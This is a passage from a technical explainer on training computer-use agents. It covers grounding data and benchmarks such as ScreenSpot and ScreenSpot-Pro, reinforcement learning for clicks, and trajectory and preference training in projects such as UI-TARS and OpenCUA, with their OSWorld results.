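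These methods are slower because one click may need two or more calls to the model. As *What Happens Before Decoding?* (2026) points out, they also leave the model's internal processing unchanged, so each pass still has to pick the target in one attempt. If the first answer lands in the wrong part of the screen, the crop may not contain the right button.

### Adding sight to a text-only model

These methods assume a base model that already accepts images, but developers can also start from a text-only model. CogAgent, for example, descends from one. Hong and colleagues list its language model as Vicuna-1.5-7B, a chat model derived from Meta's Llama 2, and *CogVLM* (2023) confirms that this was the starting point.

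Besides its image encoder and adapter, CogVLM has a "visual expert" in every layer of the language model, a second set of weights initially copied from the layer's own. Image tokens pass through the new weights and text tokens through the old ones, and attention then combines the two. This design preserves the original language model for text, but it increases the model from 7 billion parameters to 17 billion. CogAgent's final training stage adjusted all the weights, so it did not keep the original language model unchanged.

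*Magma* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research and several universities, joins Llama-3-8B to ConvNeXt-XXLarge, an image encoder that accepts any resolution, and trains every weight in both. The combined model has 8.6 billion parameters and can process screenshots of up to about 2,000 pixels without splitting them. Its roughly 39 million training samples include videos, robot recordings and 2.7 million screenshots from the SeeClick and Vision2UI collections.

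Simply adding robot data to screen data lowered the ScreenSpot score from 57.7 to 56.2. Yang and colleagues then put Set-of-Mark labels on the clickable elements in the training screenshots and added comparable marks and motion traces to the other data. When the model was trained on the full data set, these additions raised the score from 57.4 to 61.4. But a separate program called OmniParser supplied the boxes around the elements for that test, so the score doesn't measure the model alone.

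ShowUI did better on the same test with a quarter of the parameters and far less data, starting from a base that could already process images. The two projects differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the result helps explain why the main open agents now start from vision-language models. A text-only base also makes a baseline harder to establish, because it can't process screenshots. To measure what the conversion added, a builder would have to test the original model on the accessibility tree, then run the finished agent a second time with the same tree.

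## Teach the model to locate buttons, fields and icons

A base model may click in the wrong place even when the screenshot is legible. Qwen-VL could already locate objects in photographs, but it found the right screen element in only 5.2% of cases when Cheng and colleagues tested it. Screens are full of dense text and small symbols that photographs rarely contain, so developers teach grounding with examples made from screens.

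Each example consists of a screenshot, a phrase such as "save the document", and the rectangle around the right element, called its bounding box. The model answers with a point $(x, y)$, which is correct if

$$x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad y_{\min} \le y \le y_{\max}$$

A predicted point is correct if it lands inside the element's box, since a click anywhere on a button presses it. Grounding accuracy is the share of examples with a correct point.

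### Writing coordinates or selecting patches

Most open agents write the point to click as text. Some earlier models had a thousand extra tokens in their vocabulary, one for each position along an axis. SeeClick writes coordinates in ordinary digits, so the model needs no changes and training works as it does for any other text.

This treats digits as symbols and ignores distance. If the correct horizontal coordinate is 500 and each digit is one token, 499 is one unit away but has three wrong digits, while 590 is 90 units away but has only one. The model has to learn from many examples that 499 and 500 are close together.

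The model in *GUI-Actor* (2025) writes a special token in place of numeric coordinates. An added attention module compares that token with every image patch and gives each patch a weight. Training shifts the weight onto the target's patches. If several regions score highly, a separate verifier picks the one that best fits the instruction. According to *GUI-AIMA* (2025), the added module needs its own warm-up training. *GUI-AIMA* instead trains the attention that the base model already has. A click at the centre of the right patch can still miss a small target, because a 10-pixel icon fills only a small part of a 28-pixel patch.

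### Web pages as training data

A web page's HTML names its elements, and a browser can report where each one appears, so nobody has to label them by hand. For SeeClick, Cheng and colleagues collected about 300,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They took elements with visible text and elements with a "title" attribute, which holds the text shown when the mouse hovers over something and gave them names for icons. For phones, they used descriptions of buttons from an existing set of captions as instructions and the buttons as answers. In some examples, the model instead had to give the text at a given position. The full set had about a million samples, including 145,000 about ordinary images to preserve the model's general abilities.

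To test SeeClick, Cheng and colleagues built ScreenSpot, a set of more than 1,200 instructions on over 600 screenshots from iOS, Android, macOS, Windows and the web. Four annotators took the screenshots while using their devices normally, drew boxes around the targets and wrote the instructions. SeeClick scored 53.4%, against 5.2% for its base model and 47.4% for CogAgent, which is nearly twice as large. On desktops, SeeClick found 72.2% of the text targets but only 30.0% of the icons and other widgets.

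The training also helped with multi-step tasks. After both models were fine-tuned on the same recorded tasks, SeeClick got 20.9% of steps right on Mind2Web and Qwen-VL got 11.5%. On MiniWob, a set of simplified web tasks, SeeClick completed 67.0% and Qwen-VL completed 48.4%.

HTML labels are often terse or missing, and people describe the same button in many ways. In *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish descriptions by appearance ("hollow heart button"), by position ("button below the Pokémon shirt") and by function ("favor the Pokémon shirt"). To train their model UGround, they had a vision-language model describe each element and a language model shorten each description, then used hand-written rules to add positions. This produced 9 million elements from 773,000 web screenshots. Existing Android data and some descriptions by GPT-4o brought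 the total to 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots.

UGround, built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, scored 73.3% on ScreenSpot. When GPT-4o first rewrote each instruction as a description of the target, a model trained only on the new web data scored 76.9%, one trained only on the other data scored 73.4%, and one trained on both scored 81.4%. Gains slowed after 100,000 web screenshots, and later examples helped mainly with rarer elements, such as radio buttons and very small text.

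### Adding desktop software

Because desktop programs usually have no HTML to read, *OS-ATLAS* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used the accessibility tree instead. Its software opened programs on Windows, macOS, Linux and Android, chose actions from the tree either systematically or at random, and saved each new screen with the names and positions of its elements. The team also gathered 37 million elements from web pages but discarded most of them, partly by removing badly rendered pages and keeping at most ten elements per page.

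The finished collection has 13.58 million elements on about 2.24 million screenshots, including SeeClick's public data. Its platform coverage is uneven, with only about 54,000 screenshots from desktops, of which 1,186 show Linux and 1,339 show macOS.

Wu and colleagues trained two base models on this data. Accuracy on ScreenSpot rose from 4.3% to 70.1% for InternVL-2-4B, which had no previous screen training, and from 42.9% to 82.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Accuracy barely fell when they left out the instructions written for particular steps of a task, so plain element names were nearly sufficient. Training on web pages alone transferred poorly to phones and desktops.

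UGround complicates that last finding, because Gou and colleagues trained it without desktop screenshots. They later used the same data to train a version based on Qwen2-VL. At 7 billion parameters, it found 76.4% of desktop icons and widgets, compared with 62.9% for OS-Atlas, which used a base model of the same family and size. Varied descriptions may matter more than screenshots from every platform, although the two projects also used different training settings.

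OS-Atlas has three modes. In Grounding mode, it finds the position that matches a planner's instruction. In Action mode, it chooses the next action itself, given the task and the earlier actions. In Agent mode, a developer fine-tunes it further for particular tasks. To prepare it for choosing actions, Wu and colleagues merged different names for the same action, such as "tap" and "click", which cut the number of action types from 17 to 10. Performance dropped noticeably when they kept the conflicting names.

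The benefit of grounding training depended heavily on the base model. After fine-tuning on a set of recorded desktop tasks, the original InternVL-2-4B got 29.8% of steps right, and the version with grounding training got 84.8%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the same comparison gave 91.8% and 94.1%. These scores are a poor measure of precise clicking, because Wu and colleagues accepted any click within 14% of the screen's width from the reference point, or about 269 pixels on a screen 1920 pixels wide.

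### Sliders, table cells and text cursors

A model needs to learn actions that the names of buttons don't teach, such as dragging a slider or putting the cursor between two letters. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, made separate data for icons, components and layouts. They extracted icons from code repositories and program files. For components, they had a language model write variations on standard interface code, then rendered the code to get an image and the exact position of every part. They took layouts from design templates and real screenshots. The resulting collection, Jedi, has 4 million new examples.

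Their test, OSWorld-G, has 564 samples on screenshots from earlier agents' attempts at OSWorld, so it shows the kinds of screens that agents actually reach. Each sample took about half an hour of human work. Xie and colleagues trained Jedi-7B from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared it with other models:

| OSWorld-G accuracy, % | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Jedi-7B | UI-TARS-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text | 45.6 | 65.9 | 69.4 |
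| Recognising elements | 32.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| Understanding layout | 41.9 | 57.7 | 62.9 |
| Fine manipulation | 18.1 | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| Rejecting impossible instructions | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Overall | 31.4 | 54.1 | 57.1 |

The largest gain was in fine manipulation, where Jedi-7B slightly beat a model ten times its size. With the number of training steps held constant, accuracy was still rising when Xie and colleagues had used all their data. Adding more of only one kind of data, such as component data, gave unsteady results.

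The 54 impossible instructions ask for something that isn't on the screen, such as a Firefox icon where there is none. Jedi-7B rejected only four of them, although its training included over 2.6 million mismatched pairs of instructions and screenshots. An agent that uses such a model will usually click somewhere even when the target is missing. (This kind of rejection has nothing to do with refusing harmful requests.)

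### Reinforcement learning for clicks

Supervised fine-tuning normally gives the centre of the element as the right answer. Savarese, Xiong and Li (2025), in *GTA1*, point out that this penalises a click near the edge of a button even though the click would work. They instead use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a point inside the element's bounding box and 0 for a point outside.

For each screenshot and instruction, the model samples $N$ points. The method compares each point's reward $r_n$ with the rest of its group by computing a *group-relative advantage*:

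$$A_n = \frac{r_n - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

Suppose the model samples eight points and two hit the button. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each hit has an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx +1.73$, and each miss has $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. Training then makes the two hits more likely and the six misses less likely.

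In general, if a share $q$ of the group hits, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{miss}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

A single hit among eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65, so rare successes strongly influence training. As with whole tasks, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because the standard deviation is then zero.

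To limit each update, the method compares an answer's new probability with the one it had when the model sampled it. Call this ratio $\rho_n$. Training maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min\bigl(\rho_n A_n,\ \text{clip}(\rho_n, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_n\bigr)$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits. If $\epsilon$ were 0.2, a hit would stop pushing its own probability up after a rise of 20%.

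The starting model matters because each group needs at least one hit. Qwen2-VL-7B finds only 1.6% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, the test on professional software. If its samples hit at that average rate, at most $1 - 0.984^8$, or 12%, of groups of eight would contain a hit. Qwen2.5-VL-7B finds 27.6% of the targets, which raises the limit to 92%.

The reward also depends on accurate boxes. Animations and slow rendering can misalign a recorded box with the screenshot, so Savarese and colleagues ran the program OmniParser on each screenshot to detect the elements independently. They discarded an example if no detected box had an overlap of at least 0.3 with the recorded box, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

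They also had the model answer without writing a thought first. They report that thoughts made grounding worse on single screenshots but helped on live tasks if the model also received the goal and the earlier steps.

Reinforcement learning can work with little data. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) used 18,500 samples to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B to narrow its view of the screen with several tools, and the model reached 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The paper contrasts its sample count with UGround's roughly 10 million, but UI-TARS-1.5 already had extensive screen training. The same method raised the score of the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 26.8% to 38.7%.

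### Progress on professional software

ScreenSpot's screenshots are often cropped and its targets large. For *ScreenSpot-Pro*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,581 instructions from people with at least five years' experience of the software they were using, including AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB. The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 4K screen, those areas equal squares 76 and 408 pixels wide. Xie and colleagues object that such extreme resolutions are rare in ordinary computing, so a low score on ScreenSpot-Pro does not necessarily mean failure on an office desktop.

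When the test was released, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%, and SeeClick scored 1.1%. By February 2026, *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) reported 59.9% for its own 8-billion-parameter model. In the same comparison, GUI-Actor's 7-billion-parameter model, which selects patches, scored 44.6%, while Jedi-7B, which writes coordinates, scored 39.5%. Selecting patches is therefore a workable alternative, though the models' training data also differed.

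Much of the progress came from the base models. *BiGrounder* (2026) applied its grounding training to Qwen3.5-9B, which makes it possible to follow the gain across four generations of Qwen:

| Base model and conversion | ScreenSpot, before → after | ScreenSpot-Pro, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, SeeClick | 5.2 → 53.4 | – → 1.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, OS-Atlas-7B | 42.9 → 82.5 | 1.6 → 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Jedi-7B | 88.8 → 91.7 (v2) | 27.6 → 39.5 |
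| Qwen3.5-9B, BiGrounder | 91.8 → 92.0 (v2) | 65.2 → 65.7 |

The "v2" scores use a corrected version of ScreenSpot. In early 2024, models got most of their ability to locate interface elements from grounding training. With Qwen3.5, this training added half a point on the hard test, so a builder could reasonably skip it. However, BiGrounder's experiment used only about 110,000 samples, and there is still room to improve. *GroundAnything* (2026), for example, raised its baseline model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 65.3% to 76.0%.

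The best open result of 2026 appears to be about 80%, but this is uncertain because the figures are second-hand. *MHVF* (2026), which collects results from other publications, lists 80.9% for KV-Ground-8B, taken from a project report, and 80.1% for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B with zooming. GPT-5.5, a closed model, has 87.9% with repeated cropping. BiGrounder's 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.6%, first among the open models in its comparison. A builder would need to check the weights and licence before choosing KV-Ground or GUI-Owl.

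These rankings also mix models run alone with models aided by search procedures. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) raised Qwen3-VL from 54.8% to 68.7% by having it inspect selected regions, without additional training. Scores for the same model also differ between sources. Savarese and colleagues list 53.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, nearly ten points above its developer's figure.

### How clicks go wrong

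Cheng and colleagues found that most of SeeClick's wrong answers were close to their targets. They conclude that the model often recognised the element but did not locate it precisely.

Icons without text are harder than labelled elements for every model. POINTS-GUI-G's model finds 88.7% of text targets in office software and 62.3% of icons. In computer-aided design, the figures are 46.7% and 28.1%. Gou and colleagues trace many errors to icons whose meaning is specific to one program, such as the two cartoon people that stand for contacts in Outlook. A model is unlikely to learn these meanings from more web data, so a builder may need the program's documentation or examples from the program itself.

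Some icon errors have another cause. When Qwen3-VL inspected selected regions of the screenshot, its accuracy on design-software icons rose from 14.1% to 40.6% without any change to its weights. It must already have been able to recognise many of the icons it missed in the full screenshot.

Instructions can be at fault too. Wu and colleagues found errors in 11.3% of ScreenSpot's samples and corrected them in ScreenSpot-V2. Some questions, for example, had several valid answers, but the test accepted only one. Because of these errors, small differences between models scoring near 90% on the original test are not very informative.

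Other instructions are clear only to someone who knows the software. Xie and colleagues rewrote "Open the filter function for search settings" to mention the funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. When they rewrote instructions this way throughout OSWorld-G, accuracy generally rose, and Jedi-7B roughly matched UI-TARS-72B. A planner can supply this knowledge, but its wording matters. Two teams tested SeeClick on ScreenSpot with GPT-4o describing the targets. SeeClick found 67.0% of the web text elements in Wu and colleagues' test and 43.9% in Gou and colleagues', probably because the teams prompted GPT-4o differently.

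### Accurate clicks and unfinished tasks

Better grounding helps an agent finish more tasks. On the original OSWorld, where people completed 72.4% of tasks, GPT-4o completed 5.0% when it wrote its own coordinates. It completed 9.2% when SeeClick located the targets, 14.6% with OS-Atlas-7B, and 22.7% in 15 steps or 27.0% in 100 steps with Jedi-7B.

Jedi-7B is 91.7% accurate on ScreenSpot-V2, but errors compound over a task, as they did for Qwen2-VL's phone actions. Even with a perfect planner, ten independent clicks at that accuracy would all land only 42% of the time.

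The planner is often weaker than the grounding model. Gou and colleagues examined 60 failures from each of several test sets and found that planning errors were the main cause in every set. Most often, GPT-4o correctly described the wrong element, which even a perfect grounding model would then click. At other times it described something that wasn't there, or described the target too vaguely for even a person to find. Savarese and colleagues therefore pair their model with stronger planners such as o3 and GPT-5. Builders can benefit from logging the planner's description separately from the click, because more grounding data can fix only the failures in which the description was right.

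## Teach the model to finish tasks from recorded examples

A model can locate buttons well and still finish almost no tasks. On OSWorld-G, Qwen2.5-VL-32B finds 46.5% of the targets, and OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, an agent less than a quarter of its size, finds 45.7%. But on the live tasks of OSWorld-Verified, OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B completes 23.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B completes 3.9%. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to planning and to reasoning about earlier steps, which the agent learned from trajectories.

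A grounding example holds one screenshot and one right answer. A trajectory also records the order of the steps, the screen after each one, and sometimes how a person recovered from a slip. Supervised fine-tuning on a trajectory minimises

$$-\sum_{n} \log P(t_n, a_n \mid I, H_n, S_n)$$

This sum is small when the model gives a high probability to every recorded thought $t_n$ and action $a_n$, given the instruction $I$, the history $H_n$ and the recent screenshots $S_n$. The history comes from the recording during training, but in use it comes from the model's own earlier steps, including its mistakes. If an agent trained only on faultless recordings closes the wrong window at step 4, it is in a situation that its training data never covered. UI-TARS and OpenCUA both address this by including mistakes in the training data, though in different ways.

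### Screens, actions and tutorials in UI-TARS

Qin and colleagues trained UI-TARS from Qwen2-VL on about 50 billion tokens. Part of this data taught the model to read screens. In some exercises, it listed the elements with their type, appearance, position and function, or described the whole layout. In others, it answered questions about a screen or about elements marked with visible labels. It also learned to compare two successive screenshots, which an agent needs to do during a task to check whether its last click worked. The model described what had changed and judged whether a click or keystroke had occurred. Some pairs differed only because of an animation or a page refresh.

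The UI-TARS team translated trajectories from different sources into the model's own set of actions so that they could be combined. The public collections held about 145,000 phone trajectories and 6,400 web trajectories but none from desktops, so annotators recorded their own on PCs. These averaged 14.9 steps, compared with 9.6 for the phone trajectories and 7.1 for the web ones.

Written tutorials supplied more knowledge about software. The team started from two large public collections of web pages with text and images, trained a simple classifier on hand-picked tutorials to find similar pages, and had a language model reject false matches. After several rounds, they removed duplicates and advertisements and had a language model rewrite the text. This left about 6 million tutorials, averaging 510 text tokens and 3.3 images each, for a total of roughly 3 billion text tokens. Tutorials complement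 the recordings because they can explain why one step comes before another, though they rarely give exact click positions.

### Thoughts for actions that people recorded

A recording shows what a person did but not why, so Qin and colleagues first had a vision-language model write the missing thoughts. For each step, the model received the task, the history, the screenshot and the recorded action, and wrote a thought that would lead to that action. The prompt encouraged it to split up the task, keep the goal in mind, notice when a stage was complete, try things out, and reflect on failures.

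These thoughts can be unreliable because the model writing them is given the recorded action. If the action is a click on a gear icon, the model can write "I should open the settings" whether or not anything on the screen supports that choice. An agent trained on such thoughts may learn to justify actions without learning how to choose them.

The team therefore gave an early version of UI-TARS the same context without the recorded action and sampled several pairs of thoughts and actions. They kept a thought only if the action that followed it matched the recording. This test is better but still imperfect, because poor reasoning can lead to the right click when, for example, a dialog box has only one sensible button. The method also produces no thoughts for steps that the early model never gets right, and those are probably the steps where good reasoning would help most.

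The training data included the original recordings without thoughts as well, so the finished model can work either way.

### Self-generated attempts and corrected mistakes

The next source of data was UI-TARS itself. In each round, the current model attempted a set of instructions on hundreds of virtual PCs. Simple rules discarded attempts with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that changed nothing. A vision-language model scored the rest, and the team dropped those below a threshold. People reviewed some of the remaining attempts, found the step where an error occurred and kept only the part before it. The team then fine-tuned the model on what was left, and annotators revised the instructions for the next round. This is still supervised learning, because the good attempts simply become new examples to imitate. (The successor, UI-TARS-2, relies on reinforcement learning.)

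Filtering for clean attempts doesn't teach the model to recover from mistakes, so annotators also made two kinds of correction. Suppose the agent should bookmark a web page but clicks the close button instead. In the first kind, the annotator writes the correct thought and action for that step. In the second, the annotator keeps the wrong click and writes the next step, which acknowledges the mistake and reopens the page. During supervised training, the team counted only the corrected steps in the loss, so the model had the mistake as context but didn't learn to imitate it.

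### Preference optimisation on one wrong click

Supervised training makes the corrected action more likely but ignores the information that the original action was wrong. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. It assumes that each action $a$ in a situation $s$ has a reward $r(s,a)$, and that the probability of preferring the corrected action $a'$ to the original $a$ is

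$$P(a' \succ a \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a')}}{e^{r(s,a')}+e^{r(s,a)}} = \sigma\bigl(r(s,a')-r(s,a)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

DPO doesn't train a separate model to estimate the reward. It replaces $r(s,a)$ with $\beta \log\bigl(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)\bigr)$, where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the action's probability under the model as supervised training left it and $\pi_\theta$ is its probability under the model now in training. The constant $\beta$ controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. The loss, averaged over all correction pairs, is then

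$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a'\mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)}\right)\right]$$

In the bookmark example, with invented numbers, the supervised model gives the close button a probability of 0.6 and the bookmark icon 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before preference training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. If training changes the probabilities to 0.2 for the close button and 0.5 for the bookmark icon, the ratios become 1/3 and 2.5. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times (0.916 + 1.099) \approx 0.20$, and the loss falls to 0.597.

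The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare. If both probabilities dropped to 0.1, the loss would still fall, to 0.640, even though the correct click would be half as likely as before. A builder who uses DPO should therefore track the probability of the corrected actions as well as the loss.

### What the training added to Qwen2-VL

UI-TARS was trained first on everything except the corrections, then on the best data with the corrections included, and finally with DPO. These are its scores on the original OSWorld, averaged over three runs.

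| Model | 15 steps, before DPO | 15 steps, after DPO | 50 steps, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 17.7 | 18.7 | – |
| UI-TARS-72B | 18.8 | 22.7 | 24.6 |

Most of the improvement came before DPO, since Qwen2-VL-72B had scored only 2.42%. DPO added 3.9 points to the larger model's score. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of such a difference is at most 1.7 points, so the gain is probably not due to chance. The smaller model's gain of 1.0 point could easily be.

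UI-TARS's OSWorld score may be higher because Qin and colleagues treated a request for the user's help, or a run that never declared itself finished, as a judgement that the task was impossible. OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, so an agent that merely ran out of steps could get credit for them. Still, the 72B model scored about as well on the repaired OSWorld-Verified, where Wang and colleagues list 24.0% at 15 steps, 25.8% at 50 and 27.1% at 100.

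The effect of written thoughts depended on how familiar the tasks were. On three sets of recorded web and phone tasks that resembled the training data, UI-TARS-7B did slightly worse with thoughts than without them when it had one try per step. Qin and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reasoned about things that weren't on the screen and then acted on the error. Thoughts helped with 16 or 64 tries, but only because the right action was somewhere among the samples, and a live agent has to pick one. On AndroidWorld, a live phone test with no matching training data, thoughts helped significantly with a single try. They are therefore most likely to be worth the extra tokens on unfamiliar software.

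Like UI-TARS-72B, the 72-billion-parameter version of *Aguvis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2-VL. Xu, Wang and colleagues combined data from several platforms, added written reasoning that they call an inner monologue, and trained first on grounding and then on trajectories. Qin and colleagues report that Aguvis-72B was as accurate as UI-TARS-72B on ScreenSpot (89.2% against 88.4%) but completed only 10.3% of OSWorld, compared with 22.7% for UI-TARS. The score rose to 17.0% when GPT-4o did the planning and Aguvis-72B only located the targets, so the weakness was largely in deciding what to do. UI-TARS had desktop recordings, tutorials and corrections, but also far more data overall, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

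### How people recorded AgentNet

UI-TARS has open weights, but outsiders would have difficulty reproducing its desktop recordings. The OpenCUA team set out to publish such recordings, along with a tool for collecting more. Annotators installed the tool on their own computers, where it ran in the background and saved screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and accessibility trees. They chose from a list of around 200 applications and websites and could invent their own tasks. Reviewers rejected tasks of fewer than five steps.

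The resulting dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks: about 12,000 on Windows, 5,000 on macOS and 5,000 on Ubuntu. It covers more than 140 applications and 190 websites, and tasks average 18.6 steps. GPT-4o classified 30.6% of the tasks as involving several applications or websites. Wang and colleagues excluded OSWorld tasks so that the agent wouldn't be trained on the tasks used to test it.

A raw recording can contain thousands of tiny mouse movements and key presses. The team's software merges them into meaningful actions, turning a series of key presses into one typed string, for example. It then pairs each action with a screenshot. For a click, it goes back to the moment before the mouse began to move and uses the last visibly different frame, because the frame just before the click would show the cursor already on the button and reveal where to click.

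The best models were trained on more than the public data. OpenCUA-7B and OpenCUA-32B used 41,428 trajectories, nearly twice as many as AgentNet contains. The rest are unreleased Ubuntu recordings from Moonshot AI. OSWorld also runs on Ubuntu, so anyone who repeats the recipe with only the public data should expect a lower score.

### Adding reflective reasoning

When the team trained a model on about 27,000 recordings of screenshots and actions without any reasoning, it completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet add the reasoning in three roles. The reflector compared the screenshots before and after each action and judged whether the step was correct, wrong or redundant. The generator wrote the thought for each step, using a red marker on the screenshot and an enlarged crop that showed where the click landed. The summarizer rewrote vague task descriptions and graded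 the trajectory.

OpenCUA allowed its annotators to make mistakes, whereas earlier projects had asked for faultless demonstrations. Training skips any step that the reflector marks as wrong, but the step stays in the history so that the next thought can identify the error and correct it. One weakness, shared with the first method used for UI-TARS, is that the generator is given the recorded action when it writes a thought. The reflector checks the thought against the screenshot and the action, but the team did not resample thoughts with the action hidden.

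In one recorded run, the finished agent recovered from a mistake while trying to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. It reached the right settings page at step 4, but overlooked the "Developer mode" switch and followed a link to Chrome's online store. At step 5 it wrongly concluded that it had to sign in and clicked the button to do so. When the login page appeared, it reconsidered, went back, and found the switch at step 10. The detour took about six steps, which a generous step limit allows.

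To test the parts of the recipe, Wang and colleagues varied them on Qwen2-VL-7B and measured the OSWorld score:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training with detailed, reflective thoughts in place of short ones | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| Training on three levels of detail in place of one | 13.1 | 18.5 |
| Writing a thought before acting, in place of a one-line description | 16.9 | 18.5 |

The three levels of detail are a one-line description of the action, a thought followed by that line, and a description of the whole screen followed by both. The agent scored 17.6% when it used the most detailed level, lower than with the middle one. The team found that descriptions of irrelevant elements could mislead the agent.

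If each score comes from one run, the standard deviation of a difference is up to 2.8 points. In that case, the table gives fairly good evidence for mixing the levels, weaker evidence for reflective thoughts, and almost none for which format works best in use. The first comparison used a smaller set of 17,000 recordings, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

Using several past screenshots worked much better than using one, but increasing the number from three to five brought little improvement and used about 3,000 more tokens. Adding general text to roughly the same amount of computer-use data helped slightly, so a builder can include such text to preserve the model's general abilities without weakening the agent.

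### More recordings, from people or from random exploration

Adding recordings kept raising the scores. With 7,000 Ubuntu trajectories, Qwen2-VL reached 9.8% on OSWorld. With 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS, it reached 18.5%, although most of the added data came from other operating systems. Averaged over three tests, going from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu trajectories improved performance by 72%, and going from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and macOS trajectories improved it by 125%. In both cases, performance grew roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so doubling the recordings within these ranges raises the score by about 40%.

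Recordings from the target system were still the most useful. Models trained on Ubuntu data did better on OSWorld, and those trained on Windows and macOS data did better on Windows tasks. A company that wants an agent for its own Windows software should record people using that software, even if a large public collection is available.

*ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) relied less on human recordings. The team first let models such as GPT-4o and Claude explore software on their own, but the models kept making similar choices and missed much of it. A program that picked actions at random, with rules to avoid pointless repetition, reached many more screens. Its actions served no goal, so the team cut its runs into short sequences of related screens and had language models describe what happened in each. This produced about 15,000 trajectories, and human experts added 4,000 with real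 goals. The collection covers Windows, macOS, Linux, Android, iOS and the web, and also includes 17.1 million grounding samples.

The random sequences teach how menus and dialogs respond but say little about how to plan a long task. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that they improved planning. ScaleCUA, built on Qwen2.5-VL, completed 47.4% of a revised set of live web tasks, 26.6 points above its baseline. (The similarly named *SCALECUA* (2026) is a different project, which uses reinforcement learning.)

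### The same base before and after conversion

OpenCUA reports scores for base models and finished agents on the same version of OSWorld-Verified, which allows a more direct measurement of what conversion adds. The last column gives the share of the base model's failures that conversion removed at 100 steps.

| Base model → conversion | 15 steps | 100 steps | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B → OpenCUA-72B | 4.4 → 39.0 | 5.0 → 45.0 | 42% |
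| Qwen2.5-VL-32B → OpenCUA-32B | 3.0 → 29.7 | 3.9 → 34.8 | 32% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B → OpenCUA-A3B | 9.7 → 16.9 | 10.3 → 17.7 | 8% |

Kimi-VL-A3B had the highest starting score of the three base models but became the weakest agent. It uses only 3 billion parameters at a time and received less training than the other two when it was converted into an agent. A low score at release is therefore a poor guide to how capable an agent somebody could build from a model.

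After training, the models also gained more from extra steps. Raising the budget from 15 to 100 steps added less than one point to each base model's score, but 6.0 points to OpenCUA-72B's and 5.1 to OpenCUA-32B's. Extra steps help only an agent that is still making progress, so this fits the idea that training taught the models to persist and recover from mistakes.

### New ability or a new format

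A ninefold improvement over the base model may suggest that OpenCUA learned to use a computer from scratch. The team's offline test gives a different picture. It contains 100 tasks that were kept out of training, accepts several valid actions at each step, and puts the model on the correct path every time:

| Correct steps, % | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | OpenCUA-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, drags and scrolls | 66.6 | 81.9 |
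| Typing and shortcuts | 47.2 | 66.1 |
| Stopping at the right time | 41.5 | 55.7 |
| All steps | 64.8 | 79.1 |

The base model already chose a correct action 64.8% of the time. At that rate, a task of ten independent steps has a 1.3% chance of being finished, and raising the accuracy to 79.1% increases the chance to 9.6%. A gain of 14 points per step therefore multiplies finished tasks by about seven, close to the ninefold rise on the live desktop. The calculation leaves out recovery from mistakes and underestimates both live scores, but it shows how a moderate gain in reliability can look like a new skill.

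Some of those 14 points probably come from familiarity with the test's format. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their models benefit from training on the same kinds of tasks and actions that the test uses. On the live desktop, a base model may lose even more points if the harness parses its coordinates or action names incorrectly.

But learning the format can't be the whole explanation, because adding reasoning to the recordings taught the model something that the actions alone did not. The model that trained on 27,000 recordings without reasoning scored only 4.4%, even though it had plenty of examples of the actions to learn from. Qwen2-VL scored 18.5% after training on a similar number of recordings with reasoning added.

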